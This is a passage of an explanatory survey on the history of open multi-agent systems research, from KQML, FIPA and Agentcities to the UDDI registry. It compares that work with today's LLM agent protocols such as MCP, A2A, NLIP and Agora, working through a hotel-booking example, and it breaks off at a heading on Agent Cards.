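# What earlier research on open multi-agent systems teaches about today's AI agent ecosystems

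## What open agent systems were meant to do, and what LLM agents use today

Multi-agent systems research, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies how programs with their own goals and information cooperate or compete. Between about 1980 and 2010, part of the field worked on an especially hard case, in which programs belonging to different people had to find one another over a network and do business with no earlier contact. Researchers built directories, message languages, negotiation protocols and rule-enforcing software for these programs. Since late 2024, companies have been building similar tools for agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude.

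### A hotel booking between strangers

An agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf and, unlike an ordinary web service, decides for itself how to respond to messages and events. A booking form confirms any valid request for an available room, but a hotel's agent might refuse the request, quote a higher price because a conference is in town, or wait for a better offer.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a quiet double room in New York for three nights in March, at no more than $250 a night. The agent contacts other agents, owned by hotels and booking firms, that it has never dealt with. These businesses want a high price or a commission, and the traveller's agent cannot read their agents' code to learn how they set prices or whether they honour bookings.

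These agents form an open system, which agents from different builders and owners may enter and leave, and whose members cannot inspect one another's code. In a closed deployment, one organisation or a fixed group of partners builds or admits every participant. A hotel chain that ran agents for its own reception desks, housekeeping and pricing would have a closed deployment, however many agents it ran. The chain can order all its programmers to use the same term for a double room and can read the logs when a booking goes missing, but unrelated owners in an open system cannot impose terms on one another or read one another's logs.

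The booking involves six jobs, and different early technologies took them on.

| Job | In the hotel booking | Early technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Find a partner | Learn which agents offer rooms in New York | Directories, where agents register what they offer and search for others; semantic matchmakers, which compare requests and offers by meaning |
| Understand it | Tell an offer from a firm promise, and know what "double" means | Agent communication languages; ontologies, which are shared machine-readable vocabularies |
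| Agree terms | Settle the price, the dates and the cancellation policy | The contract net, in which a manager announces a task, contractors bid and the manager awards the task; other negotiation protocols |
| Keep rules | Pay the deposit on time; do not reserve ten rooms to use one | Electronic institutions, software that lets agents interact only through defined roles, scenes and permitted messages; norms, which state what agents must, may or must not do |
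| Judge reliability | Estimate whether a very cheap hotel will honour the booking | Trust and reputation models |
| Check conduct | Establish afterwards whether the hotel kept its word | Social commitments, which are publicly recorded promises between agents; verification methods |

Each technology handled one or two of these jobs and took the rest for granted. The contract net, for example, lets the traveller's agent choose among bids, but it assumes that the hotels' agents have received the announcement and understand its terms in the same way. It also does not ensure that the winning bid is honest. A traveller needs all six jobs done at once, so how the technologies fit together mattered as much as how well each one worked.

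### From distributed AI to the LLM protocols

Research on multi-agent systems took shape around 1980 as distributed artificial intelligence. In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge (2026) recalls that its original metaphor was a team of experts with different skills, solving a problem that none could solve alone. Experts on one team have no reason to cheat one another. Researchers began to consider strangers with conflicting interests only as the field broadened to cover everything that can happen when AI systems interact.

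In the early 1990s, researchers in the United States designed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). Each message has a label, called a performative, that identifies it as a kind of act, such as informing or requesting.

FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, followed in 1996 as a Swiss not-for-profit body. Despite the word "physical" in its name, its standards concern software. Its members included universities and large companies such as Hewlett-Packard, IBM, BT, Sun Microsystems and Fujitsu. They wanted a full set of standards for how agents communicate and for the platforms that run them. FIPA published its own message language in 1997 and 1998, and also specified a directory, services for managing agents and carrying messages, and standard conversation patterns. The JADE framework became the most widely deployed software built to these standards. Commercial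 support never reached the level the founders had hoped for. The Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005, and a standards committee of the engineering association IEEE took its place.

Meanwhile, a second community approached the problem through data. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed the Semantic Web, in which publishers would annotate their pages in formal vocabularies so that programs could draw conclusions from them. In the standard example, personal agents arrange a medical appointment by reasoning over data from several sites. By 2006 Berners-Lee and colleagues conceded that the idea "remains largely unrealised". Simpler successors did spread, and in 2016 annotations in one shared vocabulary, Schema.org, appeared on more than 31% of web pages.

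In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), a survey they have since extended into 2026, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues measured these waves by counting publications. Works that mention agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at about 44 per 100,000 computer science publications. "Semantic web service" peaked in 2008 at about 143, and "agentic AI" stood at about 807 in the first five months of 2026. These counts depend on the search phrase, and they reflect research fashion much more than use. The survey's more useful idea is that the work of supplying meaning has moved twice. FIPA assigned it to the platform and its message types, so a hotel's agent had to label an offer as an offer. The Semantic Web moved it to the data, so the hotel had to mark up its price in a formal vocabulary. LLM agents move it to the model, which reads "from $210, free cancellation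 until 6 p.m." much as a person would, so the hotel need not mark up anything.

The current protocols build on that ability. OpenAI introduced function calling, a structured way for its own models to invoke tools, in June 2023. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 as a standard for any vendor, and Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on 9 April 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source projects, in June 2025. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists half a dozen competing protocols, including a discovery protocol that people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in the summer of 2026.

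### One tool call through MCP

Without tools, an LLM can only produce text. If asked to organise a trip, it can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to carry them out, as Granados (2026) notes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers could connect models to calendars or databases, but every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). The introduction to the standard by Model Context Protocol (2026) compares MCP to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same kind of socket.

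An MCP server is a program that offers tools. An MCP client is the component of an AI application that communicates with a server. For example, the traveller's agent might check the weather in New York before it chooses between two hotels. The call below follows the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification.

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns an entry named `get_weather`, with a one-line description in English and a formal statement of the input it needs: a location, given as a city name or zip code.
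2. The LLM reads the description, selects the tool and supplies "New York" as the location.
3. The client sends the server a call with the tool's name and that input.
4. The server returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy, and the client passes it to the LLM, which carries on with the trip.

Earlier systems could not take the second step. A formal schema fixes the shape of the input, but the LLM chooses the tool based on an ordinary English sentence. It can also recover from mistakes. If it requests a past date from a flight tool, the server returns an error message in plain words, and the LLM can correct the date and try again. This flexibility also creates a risk, because a server's owner may describe a tool falsely. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations about a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it recommends that a person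 always be able to refuse a call.

MCP also fits the web better than FIPA's standards did. Petrova and colleagues attribute part of FIPA's trouble to its long, stateful conversations, which were poorly suited to the web's simple, independent requests. MCP originally used an opening handshake and sessions, but the version released on 28 July 2026 dropped both (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity.

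### One delegated task through A2A

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that MCP covers an agent's use of a tool, while A2A covers the delegation of work from one agent to another. A weather tool, for example, performs one operation and returns the result. Finding and booking a room may take an hour, several decisions and a question back to the traveller, so the traveller's agent needs another agent to do it. A2A's designers assumed that the other agent is opaque, which is the condition that defines an open system. The client cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans.

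The traveller's agent starts by fetching the booking firm's Agent Card, a file at a fixed path on the firm's web domain. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists the card's main fields as the agent's name and provider, the network addresses where it can be reached, the accepted login methods, and a list of skills, each with a description, tags and example prompts. Booking.com publishes such a card and uses it to announce an MCP server, a program that offers tools, according to *Booking.com Announces Its MCP Server In An A2A Card* (Lane, 2026).

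The traveller's agent then logs in and sends a message requesting a quiet double room for three nights, at most $250. The firm's agent could answer at once, but here it opens a task, with an identifier that both sides use from then on, and the task's state changes from "submitted" to "working". The firm's agent may well use MCP to search a room database, but the traveller's agent doesn't see this. When the only suitable room turns out to be non-refundable, the firm's agent sets the state to "input required" and the task pauses. The traveller's agent accepts the condition, work resumes, and the task ends as "completed". Its output, which A2A calls an artifact, is a booking confirmation. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected. Once it has ended, it accepts no more messages.

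This only partly covers the six jobs. The traveller's agent could fetch the card only because it already knew the firm's domain. Private registries of cards exist, but Rijo notes that the specification defines no standard way to query one. The LLMs on either side have to interpret the messages themselves. The agents can haggle when a task pauses for input, but the task states include no bid, counter-offer or award. None of the card's main fields records how earlier customers fared. The firm's own agent reports the task as "completed", so that status does not prove that the traveller has a room.

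### What "failed to deploy" means

Historians of the field often treat the early open systems as a failure. They failed in the sense that no lasting public network emerged in which independently owned agents regularly found and dealt with one another. But laboratories built many working prototypes, some of which were connected through Agentcities, a public test network of the early 2000s, and companies ran closed agent systems in factories and logistics. Petrova and colleagues similarly describe agents as largely confined to "research prototypes and closed systems".

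LLM agents have not clearly passed the same test. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), but an organisation can back the standard without using it to connect with unfamiliar agents. Marc Dougherty, a developer who favours the protocol, wrote in September 2026 that its usage remained low and that the most advanced multi-agent work still ran on a single machine (*Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*). Some production use is closed in the old sense. Engineers at the cloud data company Eon moved three of their assistant's specialist agents into separate programs and connected them through A2A, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Although all the agents were Eon's own, the engineers found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about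 sources for a second person to check an answer.

How much the older research can teach depends partly on why its open networks never formed. Petrova and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck was the agents, which lacked the general reasoning to make elaborate standards worth adopting. If so, LLMs have removed that bottleneck. But in the same survey, they attribute the Semantic Web's failure more to incentives than to technology, because annotation was expensive and no business model paid for it. A more capable agent does not by itself give a hotel a reason to deal with strangers' agents, or a traveller a reason to trust the hotel's agent.

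In his keynote at AAMAS, the field's main conference, in Cyprus in May 2026, Wooldridge asked what lessons three decades of research into multi-agent systems can offer in the era of LLM agents. He cited co-Scientist, a research system from Google DeepMind, as an example of exactly the structure the founders had envisaged, a team of specialists working on one problem. His question covers all of that research, but a team inside one company is an example of only the cooperative half.

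## Agent communication languages: messages with a defined meaning

If a hotel's agent sends "double room, $240", the traveller's agent has to know whether this is a price list, a firm offer or a demand for payment. Agent communication languages label every message with its purpose. The two main ones, KQML and the FIPA Agent Communication Language (ACL), took their labels from a philosophical theory of human speech.

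### Speech acts and KQML

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people use sentences to act as well as to describe. Someone who says "I promise to pay" makes a promise by saying so. AI researchers liked the idea because a program can plan an utterance like any other action. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2018) describe a 1979 version by Cohen and Perrault in which every speech act has preconditions and an effect. Before requesting a room, a speaker must want it, believe that the hearer can provide it, and believe that the hearer thinks so too. The effect is only that the hearer learns what the speaker wants, so the hearer can still refuse.

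KQML came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme that US government agencies began to fund around 1990 so that expert systems and databases could exchange knowledge. *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, by Labrou and Finin, two of KQML's developers, describes how the programme divided the problem among three languages. KQML expressed the sender's attitude, such as asking or asserting, a second language expressed the facts, and a third defined the vocabulary. In the paper's example, an agent sends a stock server the performative `ask-one` with the content `(PRICE IBM ?price)`, and the server answers with `tell` and the price, 114. KQML software could deliver both messages without interpreting the content.

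At first, KQML defined its performatives only informally. When Labrou and Finin wrote exact conditions for them, their definition of `tell` required the sender to know that the receiver wanted the information. A hotel's agent could therefore answer a question about rooms but could not volunteer that it had a room. They proposed another performative, `proactive-tell`, to allow this.

### One FIPA message, field by field

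FIPA ACL kept KQML's layout and separation of label from content, and formally defined each of its own 22 labels. Suppose the traveller's agent has asked whether a double room is free for three nights in March. The hotel's answer below uses all thirteen fields in FIPA's message standard (2002). Only the performative is mandatory, and a real answer would omit several of the others.

```
(inform
  :sender          (agent-identifier :name desk@hotel.example)
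  :receiver        (set (agent-identifier :name helper@traveller.example))
  :reply-to        (set (agent-identifier :name bookings@hotel.example))
  :content         "((free double-room march-10 march-13))"
  :language        fipa-sl
  :encoding        US-ASCII
  :ontology        hotel
  :protocol        fipa-query
  :conversation-id helper@traveller.example-17
  :reply-with      answer-1
  :in-reply-to     question-1
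  :reply-by        20270201T180000000)
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| performative (`inform`) | Identifies the kind of act: the sender asserts that something is true |
| `sender`, `receiver` | Name the agent that performs the act and the agent or agents it addresses |
| `reply-to` | Redirects further messages, here from the front desk to the bookings agent |
| `content` | Holds the assertion itself |
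| `language` | Names the formal language of the content, here FIPA's Semantic Language |
| `encoding` | Specifies how the content's characters become bytes |
| `ontology` | Names the vocabulary that defines `free` and `double-room` |
| `protocol` | Names the conversation pattern, here a question and its answer |
| `conversation-id` | Separates this conversation from others that run at the same time |
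| `reply-with` | Gives this message a label for the receiver to quote |
| `in-reply-to` | Quotes the label of the question |
| `reply-by` | Sets the latest time at which the sender would like a reply, here 6 p.m. on 1 February |

### What "inform" means

The definitions of the labels are in a companion standard, the Communicative Act Library. There, FIPA (2002) lets agent i inform agent j of a proposition φ if

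Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

and gives the intended effect as Bⱼφ.

Bᵢφ means that the sender believes φ. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Bifⱼφ means that the receiver believes either that φ is true or that it is false. Uifⱼφ means that the receiver is unsure but leans one way or the other. So the sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender hopes that the receiver will come to believe φ.

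In the booking, i is the hotel's agent, j is the traveller's agent, and φ is "a double room is free from 10 to 13 March". The first half of the condition requires sincerity, so the hotel's agent must believe that the room is free. The second half is about relevance. If the hotel's agent already believes that the traveller's agent has a view on whether the room is free, it should choose another act, but it need not find out what the traveller's agent thinks. FIPA provides `confirm` for a receiver that thinks φ likely but is unsure, and `disconfirm` for one that believes something false.

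The intended effect, Bⱼφ, may not follow, because FIPA leaves the receiver free to disbelieve the message, depending on how far it trusts the sender. The traveller's agent can conclude only that the hotel's agent believes the room is free and wants to be believed. Even this holds only among sincere agents, and a footnote in FIPA's standard puts insincere ones outside its scope. In *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, a critical review of FIPA's standards, Poslad (2007) called the assumption of sincerity unrealistic for real electronic commerce. Outsiders also cannot look inside a program to check its beliefs, which became a central problem for research on verification.

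The message also does not reserve the room. FIPA defined its `agree` act as informing the other agent that one intends to do something, so a hotel that agreed to hold the room would only be reporting its current intention. The traveller most needs a promise, which Poslad counted among the acts that FIPA's set could only simulate.

### Where the scheme broke

The line `:ontology hotel` names a vocabulary but does not supply it. Programmers on both sides had to build the same definitions into their agents beforehand. Otherwise `free` might mean "available" to one agent and "without charge" to the other. FIPA provided a `not-understood` message, which includes a reason, but admitted that the other agent might not understand the reason either. An agent that misreads a term without noticing has no reason to send one. In 2007 Poslad thought widespread agreement on such vocabularies might be at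 least a decade away.

KQML had a different problem because its designers left so much open. Communities could add their own performatives, and each project devised its own way to name agents, register them and deliver messages. No public service let a new agent register by sending a message. Labrou and Finin report that systems using KQML often could not work together, largely because of small differences in these conventions. FIPA ACL, which came later, looked almost identical to KQML but had different definitions, so exact translation between the two was generally impossible.

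FIPA did better on basic compatibility. In tests in 1999 and 2001, three agent platforms, JADE, FIPA-OS and ZEUS, needed only minor changes before their core functions worked together. But platforms can pass such a test by parsing one another's messages correctly, without using the logic of belief that defines what the messages mean.

That logic was hard to implement. An agent that followed the definitions literally would have to store beliefs about other agents' beliefs and reason over them. Labrou and Finin point out that such logics were often impossible to compute or had no efficient implementation. Developers in FACTS, a European project that tested FIPA's standards from 1998 to 2000, found belief-based agents complex to build and often could not tell intentions from desires in their own code. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* states that even JADE, the most widely deployed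 platform, did not explicitly handle these definitions, and describes an extension meant to do so.

Most developers relied on fixed conversation patterns instead. In a question-and-answer pattern, an `inform` that follows a question is the answer, regardless of what either agent believes. FIPA's message standard warned that working without such patterns was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". In practice, the labels were useful because programs could use them to choose what to do next, and the formal meanings mattered much less.

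These patterns contributed to FIPA's poor fit with the web, where each request is independent, because an agent in the middle of a negotiation must remember which step it has reached. Poslad judged that putting the whole context of an agent conversation into every message would be very challenging, which is why FIPA agents tended to keep it in memory. KQML was older than the web, and its agents used names such as "labrou" that did not indicate a network address. Labrou and Finin urged the field to adopt web formats and web-style naming.

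### Messages without a label for the act

An A2A message has no performative and no ontology field. Google Cloud's reference documentation lists message, context and task identifiers, the sender's role, the content, and optional metadata and extensions. The context identifier works like FIPA's `conversation-id`. The text normally conveys the purpose of the message. In an example from Solace Agent Mesh's *A2A Protocol*, the text is "Analyze the quarterly sales data", and the receiving LLM has to infer from the wording that this is an instruction.

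A2A's task states now convey part of what performatives did. "Rejected" corresponds roughly to FIPA's `refuse`, and "failed" to its `failure`, so ordinary code can react to either outcome without an LLM. But such code cannot tell from an A2A message's standard fields whether the hotel has asked a question, quoted a price or made a binding offer.

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) relies on ordinary language even more openly. Ecma International (2025), a standards body in Geneva, published it on 10 December 2025 as five standards and an explanatory guide. An open-source consortium had begun work on it in March 2024, according to Ecma's history of the protocol (Ecma International, 2025). The AI Alliance (2025) lists IBM, Red Hat, Cisco and ServiceNow among the companies involved.

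The core standard, Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), requires three fields: a format, a subformat and the content. Every agent must accept at least English text. An optional field marks "control" messages, which concern matters such as policies and settings. All other messages count as data. NLIP also addresses the problem of memory by letting the hotel's agent attach a token to its message, which the traveller's agent must send back unchanged. If the token holds the state of the conversation, any copy of the hotel's server can continue it.

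NLIP's designers expect each agent to translate the text into its own internal structure, so the two sides need no common schema. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), a presentation of the design, gives the example of an agent that writes that it is running locally on port 8000. One program might store this as a host and a port, and another as a single address. In another example, the translation goes wrong: an agent tells a registry that its operations are safe to repeat, and the registry's LLM records the opposite. The agent corrects the mistake when the registry reads its record back, but the core standard does not require this read-back. A hotel's agent that skipped it could record the wrong dates without anyone noticing until the traveller arrived.

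Other protocols have the same gap. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 protocols and found increasingly mature support for delivering and formatting messages, but little for clarifying or verifying what the messages mean. A human travel agent asked to book a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield. The protocols don't require agents to ask, so developers write such checks into prompts and wrapper code. Two agents can therefore both comply with A2A even if only one asks.

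### Does ordinary language replace a shared ontology?

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary language makes a poor protocol. It is ambiguous, because "a car is coming" may be a plain statement or a warning to get out of the road. Generating messages with LLMs is also expensive, and the paper's authors expect this cost to far exceed all others in a large system. When a misunderstanding causes a failure, developers struggle to find and fix it. The paper recommends structured formats inspired by KQML for routine messages, and ordinary language for first contact and errors.

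Their argument about cost is stronger than their evidence on ambiguity. They cite a study that attributed 37% of failures in LLM teams to misalignment or poor coordination between agents. Agents can coordinate badly for many reasons, so this figure does not show how many failures came from the wording of messages. They also report the opposing view, that ordinary language is good enough and engineers can trim it. One method cut the use of tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process and providers charge for) by 28% to 73%, but it required costly training that did not transfer to other tasks.

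The main reply is that LLMs remove the need to agree on an ontology in advance. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) observes that LLMs trained on huge amounts of text seem to acquire an implicit understanding of many concepts, whatever their internal design. Two agents from different companies can therefore discuss rooms, dates and deposits without their programmers first agreeing on what those terms mean.

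The reply is convincing about starting a conversation, but less so about settling exact terms. Both agents understand "free cancellation until 6 p.m.", yet the phrase does not specify the day or the time zone. A formal vocabulary can require the hotel to state both, but only if the hotel has already adopted it. The practical question is therefore when to adopt one. FIPA required everyone to do so before the first message, whereas LLM agents can wait until a particular exchange needs the precision.

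### Agora: agreeing on a format after meeting

Marro and colleagues built a system called Agora on this idea. They argue that no single format is at once versatile, efficient and easy for developers to support, so agents should switch between formats. Their first demonstration paired a London guided-tour company's agent, running on Llama 3, with a weather service's agent, running on GPT-4o.

1. The tour agent asked for a forecast in English, and the weather agent replied in English.
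2. As the cost of repeated questions grew, the two agents negotiated a format. A request would contain a location and a date. The answer would contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four words for the conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy.
3. They recorded the format in a plain-text protocol document. A hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the text, identifies the document, so no central body has to assign names.
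4. Each agent wrote a short program to handle its side, and later forecasts no longer needed an LLM to write or read the messages. If a program fails, Agora's agents can return to English.

The protocol document is in effect a very small ontology that the agents wrote after they met. Negotiating it and writing the programs cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for one exchange in English, so it paid for itself by the third use.

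The second demonstration had 85 assistant agents and 15 service agents, which offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food delivery. The agents ran on three different LLMs and handled 1,000 queries. The total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone, and the gap widened as agents shared more protocol documents. These figures do not measure accuracy. The researchers had also told the agents which addresses belonged to which services, so the agents did not have to find one another.

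Negotiating a format saves resources only when the agents use it repeatedly. An agent that books one hotel a year for a traveller would use more resources negotiating a format with the hotel than the format would save. It could instead download a document that other agents had written, but a document that thousands of strangers reuse is close to a public standard, and someone has to keep it up to date.

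### Free text against structured messages

*CypherMAS* (2026) suggests that the better message format depends heavily on the model. It tested how reliably teams of LLM agents pass messages through networks of different shapes, using either strict tool calls or free text. Free text raised the average success rate for seven of eleven models and lowered it for the other four. With free text, the small model Qwen3.5-9B improved from 1% to 48% on a star-shaped network, where a single sentence could hold the full routing instruction, but it stayed near zero on a ring. The effect on the number of LLM calls also varied by model. On a chain, Qwen3.6-27B made 549 calls with strict messages and 1,156 with free text, because wordy requests led to repeated confirmations. For GLM-5.2, free text reduced the number from 1,248 to 573.

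Some models cannot produce the required format. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared plain-language with structured tool calls in 14 models. Calling a tool is simpler than conversing with another agent, but it raises the same problem of format. Two models scored zero with structured calls, mostly because they wrote invalid JSON, the standard data format. GPT-5 did almost equally well either way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7 percentage points higher with structured calls. Plain language used 25.2% fewer tokens overall, which is evidence against the assumption that it always costs more. Agora saved money differently, by having its agents stop calling the LLM.

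Structure has clearer benefits where agents must pass on evidence. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) examined when better prompts improve an LLM team's work, and compared free text with two kinds of template. Gains reached 2.4 points when agents filled in set headings in their own words, and 4.3 points when they also had to choose from fixed options. The gains were largest on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two small models succeeded in all 30 runs of each structured condition. Such results are hard to compare with free text because a scoring program finds a price more easily in a labelled field than in a paragraph.

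On their own, LLM agents do not seem to develop an efficient shared vocabulary with a particular partner. People who repeatedly describe the same pictures to each other soon settle on short names for them. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) gave LLM agents this kind of task and found that they could succeed without forming such agreements with their partners. In successful rounds they used about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for humans. Agora's agents did arrive at a compact format, but they had a procedure for negotiating one and could cut costs by using it.

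## Directories: how agents register and find one another

Before two agents can exchange messages, one needs the other's address. In a closed deployment, a programmer can write the addresses into a configuration file. An open system has to let new agents announce themselves to agents that have no record of them. It also has to stop listing agents that have crashed, moved or stopped offering their services, which the early directories did badly.

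### FIPA's Directory Facilitator

FIPA modelled its directories on the telephone book. In its specification for managing agents, FIPA (2001) required two on every platform, the software environment in which a group of agents runs. The Agent Management System serves as the white pages and holds each agent's unique name and network address. The Directory Facilitator serves as the yellow pages, where agents advertise services. A hotel's entry might look like this:

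```
(df-agent-description
  :name (agent-identifier :name desk@hotel.example)
  :services (set
    (service-description
      :name book-a-room
      :type hotel-booking
      :properties (set
        (property :name city :value new-york))))
  :protocol (set fipa-request)
  :ontology (set hotel)
  :language (set fipa-sl))
```

Agents manage and search such entries with ordinary FIPA messages.

1. To register, the hotel's agent sends the directory a `request` that contains the entry. The directory replies with `agree`, and then with `inform` once it has stored the entry.
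2. To modify the entry, the agent sends a new one. This replaces the old entry completely, so an agent that wants to add airport transfers has to send the room-booking details again.
3. To search, the traveller's agent sends a partly completed entry as a template, here one with only the type `hotel-booking` and the city `new-york`. The directory returns every entry that matches those fields and ignores the rest. The values have to be identical, so the search misses a hotel that registered its type as `room-reservation`. Later research on matching by meaning tried to remove this limit.
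4. To reach agents on other platforms, the directory forwards the query to directories that have registered with it, and they can forward it again. By default, the search follows one chain of directories to its end before it starts on the next. The traveller's agent can cap the length of the chain and the number of results.
5. To leave, the hotel's agent asks the directory to deregister it.

FIPA called the directory a "trusted, benign custodian", but the directory does not check whether a description is true. A hotel's agent that has advertised rooms may still refuse every booking. If the agent crashes before it deregisters, its entry can stay in place because FIPA's 2001 entry format includes no expiry date.

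In August 2000, FIPA made every field of a directory entry optional so that agents could use the same format for search templates, in which some fields must be blank. This made the entries less informative, because a hotel's entry, for example, could leave out what the hotel offered.

### Agentcities, 2001 to 2005

Agentcities used these directories across the public internet. It began in October 2001, when organisations in 14 cities started their agent platforms simultaneously. Six months later it had 41 platforms in 21 countries, built with 12 software packages. Willmott, Dale and colleagues report these figures in *The Agentcities Network Architecture* and describe the network as the largest agent environment deployed so far.

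Its designers added three central directories, for platforms, agents and services, rather than relying on local directories to forward queries to one another. Platform owners signed up on a website. The platform directory then regularly pinged each platform and listed as live only those that answered correctly. The agent and service directories collected their entries from the local directories on the live platforms.

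The original 14 platforms averaged 76% uptime over the first 166 days, so three or four were typically unreachable. Without the pings, their agents would have stayed in the search results. However, a ping shows only that a platform is running, and its agents could still be broken.

Willmott and colleagues listed the faults of their own network. It had a single root directory, whose failure could stop discovery everywhere. The Directory Facilitator indexed its entries by agent, although a traveller looking for a room does not care which agent supplies it. The directory had no place for structured descriptions of services, and most of its fields were optional. Searches could be slow because directories forwarded queries instead of sharing copies of their entries, but forwarding also kept results current, since stored copies can go out of date.

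Version 1.3.3 of FIPA-OS could not forward queries between platforms, because it did not let directories on different platforms register with one another. *Lookup agent*, by Duzlevski, a developer at the University of Saskatchewan, describes an agent that got round this by registering itself with each foreign directory. The agent read the directories' addresses from a configuration file, so somebody still had to enter them beforehand.

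Applications on the network were prototypes. In *Implementing Agent-based Web Services*, Dale, Ceccaroni and colleagues describe an Evening Organiser that planned a night out in San Francisco, such as a pizza followed by a science-fiction film. Each restaurant's agent registered services such as `BookTable` with the local directory. A "finder" agent asked the directory for all restaurants, fetched a detailed profile from each one, and kept those that met a further condition, such as serving Italian food. The organiser then chose a restaurant and booked a table.

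The restaurants were real, but the researchers gathered their details from the web and created all the restaurants' agents. Bookings went into the researchers' own database. The Evening Organiser is therefore good evidence that registration and search worked, but it provides no evidence about whether independent restaurants would have chosen to register.

According to CORDIS's *Testbed for Worldwide Agent Network*, the European Union's record of the Agentcities project, the team built a public test suite that checked whether a platform could interoperate with others. Developers corrected their platforms, several added FIPA support so they could join, and FIPA used the results to refine its standard. But Petrova and colleagues note that agents that complied with the standards still needed agreements that the standards didn't cover before they could work together. The project had to write shared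 vocabularies for hotels, restaurants, cinemas, banking and other subjects.

About 100 organisations had become involved by the end of the European project. They planned a non-profit body to maintain the network, with help from new projects in Spain, Britain and Latin America. *NETDEMO*, by Willmott, Greenwood and colleagues, describes how a successor called openNet connected live demonstrations at the AAMAS conference in Utrecht in July 2005. These included a travel planner, a community health alarm, a supply-chain portal and a board game. The organisers expected the systems to stay connected "during July 2005 and possibly beyond". Nearly four years after its launch, the network was still used mainly to show prototypes.

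### UDDI, the public registry of web services

IBM, Microsoft and SAP tried something similar for web services, which are programs that other programs call over the web. They ran a free public registry based on a standard called UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration). A company published an entry with a link to a formal description of its service. A client searched the registry, downloaded the description and called the service. Each operator ran a copy of the registry, and the copies synchronised within 24 hours.

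Kim and Rosu (2003), in *A Survey of Public Web Services*, checked whether the entries worked. Every week from August 2003 they collected the entries that referred to a web service, about 1,000 in all, and tried to download the description behind each one. They failed for about 67% of the entries. They then sent the remaining services a harmless message that no service could understand, expecting any working service to reply with a standard error. About 16% of these services were down, so just over a quarter of the entries led to a live service.

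The published version of Kim and Rosu's study extended the measurements to January 2004. By then the number of registered services had risen slightly, to about 1,200, while the number with a retrievable description had fallen slightly. Very few organisations updated a description after publishing it. Many entries had never represented a business. The site that hosted the most services was a collection of programming examples, and 54 services disappeared at once in October 2003 when a server for a Microsoft programming contest went down.

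*Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web* (Al-Masri and Mahmoud, 2008) compared UDDI registries with search engines. Their crawler gathered links to service descriptions from both, then tested whether each link worked and led to a valid description.

| | UDDI registries | Search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Links collected, October 2007 | 1,405 | 3,672 |
| Working links | 47% | 92% |
| Valid service descriptions | 17% | 80% |
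| Growth in links since October 2006 | 12.6% | 286% |

They attributed the gap mainly to upkeep. Search engines revisit pages and drop dead links, but UDDI registration was voluntary and nothing checked an address at registration or later. In 174 of the UDDI entries, the address was not even a valid web address. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UDDI, because the crawl ran almost two years after the main public registry closed, and some of the remaining entries may have stopped working in the meantime. But Kim and Rosu had found most entries dead while the registry was still running.

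The public UDDI registry closed on 12 January 2006. Andrew Hately of IBM, its acting managing director, had announced the closure to the UDDI standards committee the month before, in a message now in OASIS's mailing-list archive. He wrote that the three companies had reviewed the registry and "determined it has achieved the goals for the project", and he credited it with helping UDDI through proof of concept and testing. One recipient replied that they had thought a global directory was one of the goals. They also pointed out that the newest version of the registry had never properly left beta testing, and that the UDDI standard relied on the public registry to keep identifiers unique.

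Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry*, a blog post from one of the three companies, called the registry a tragedy of the commons because anyone could publish, but nobody funded it directly, checked quality or cleared out dead entries. The post agrees with Hately on one point, that the registry had shown that different companies' UDDI software worked together. But by Kim and Rosu's measurements, it had failed as a place where strangers could find working services. UDDI remained in private use for a time, and Microsoft and IBM continued to sell server software with UDDI registries for a company's own services.

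### Agent Cards: a description on the owner's own site

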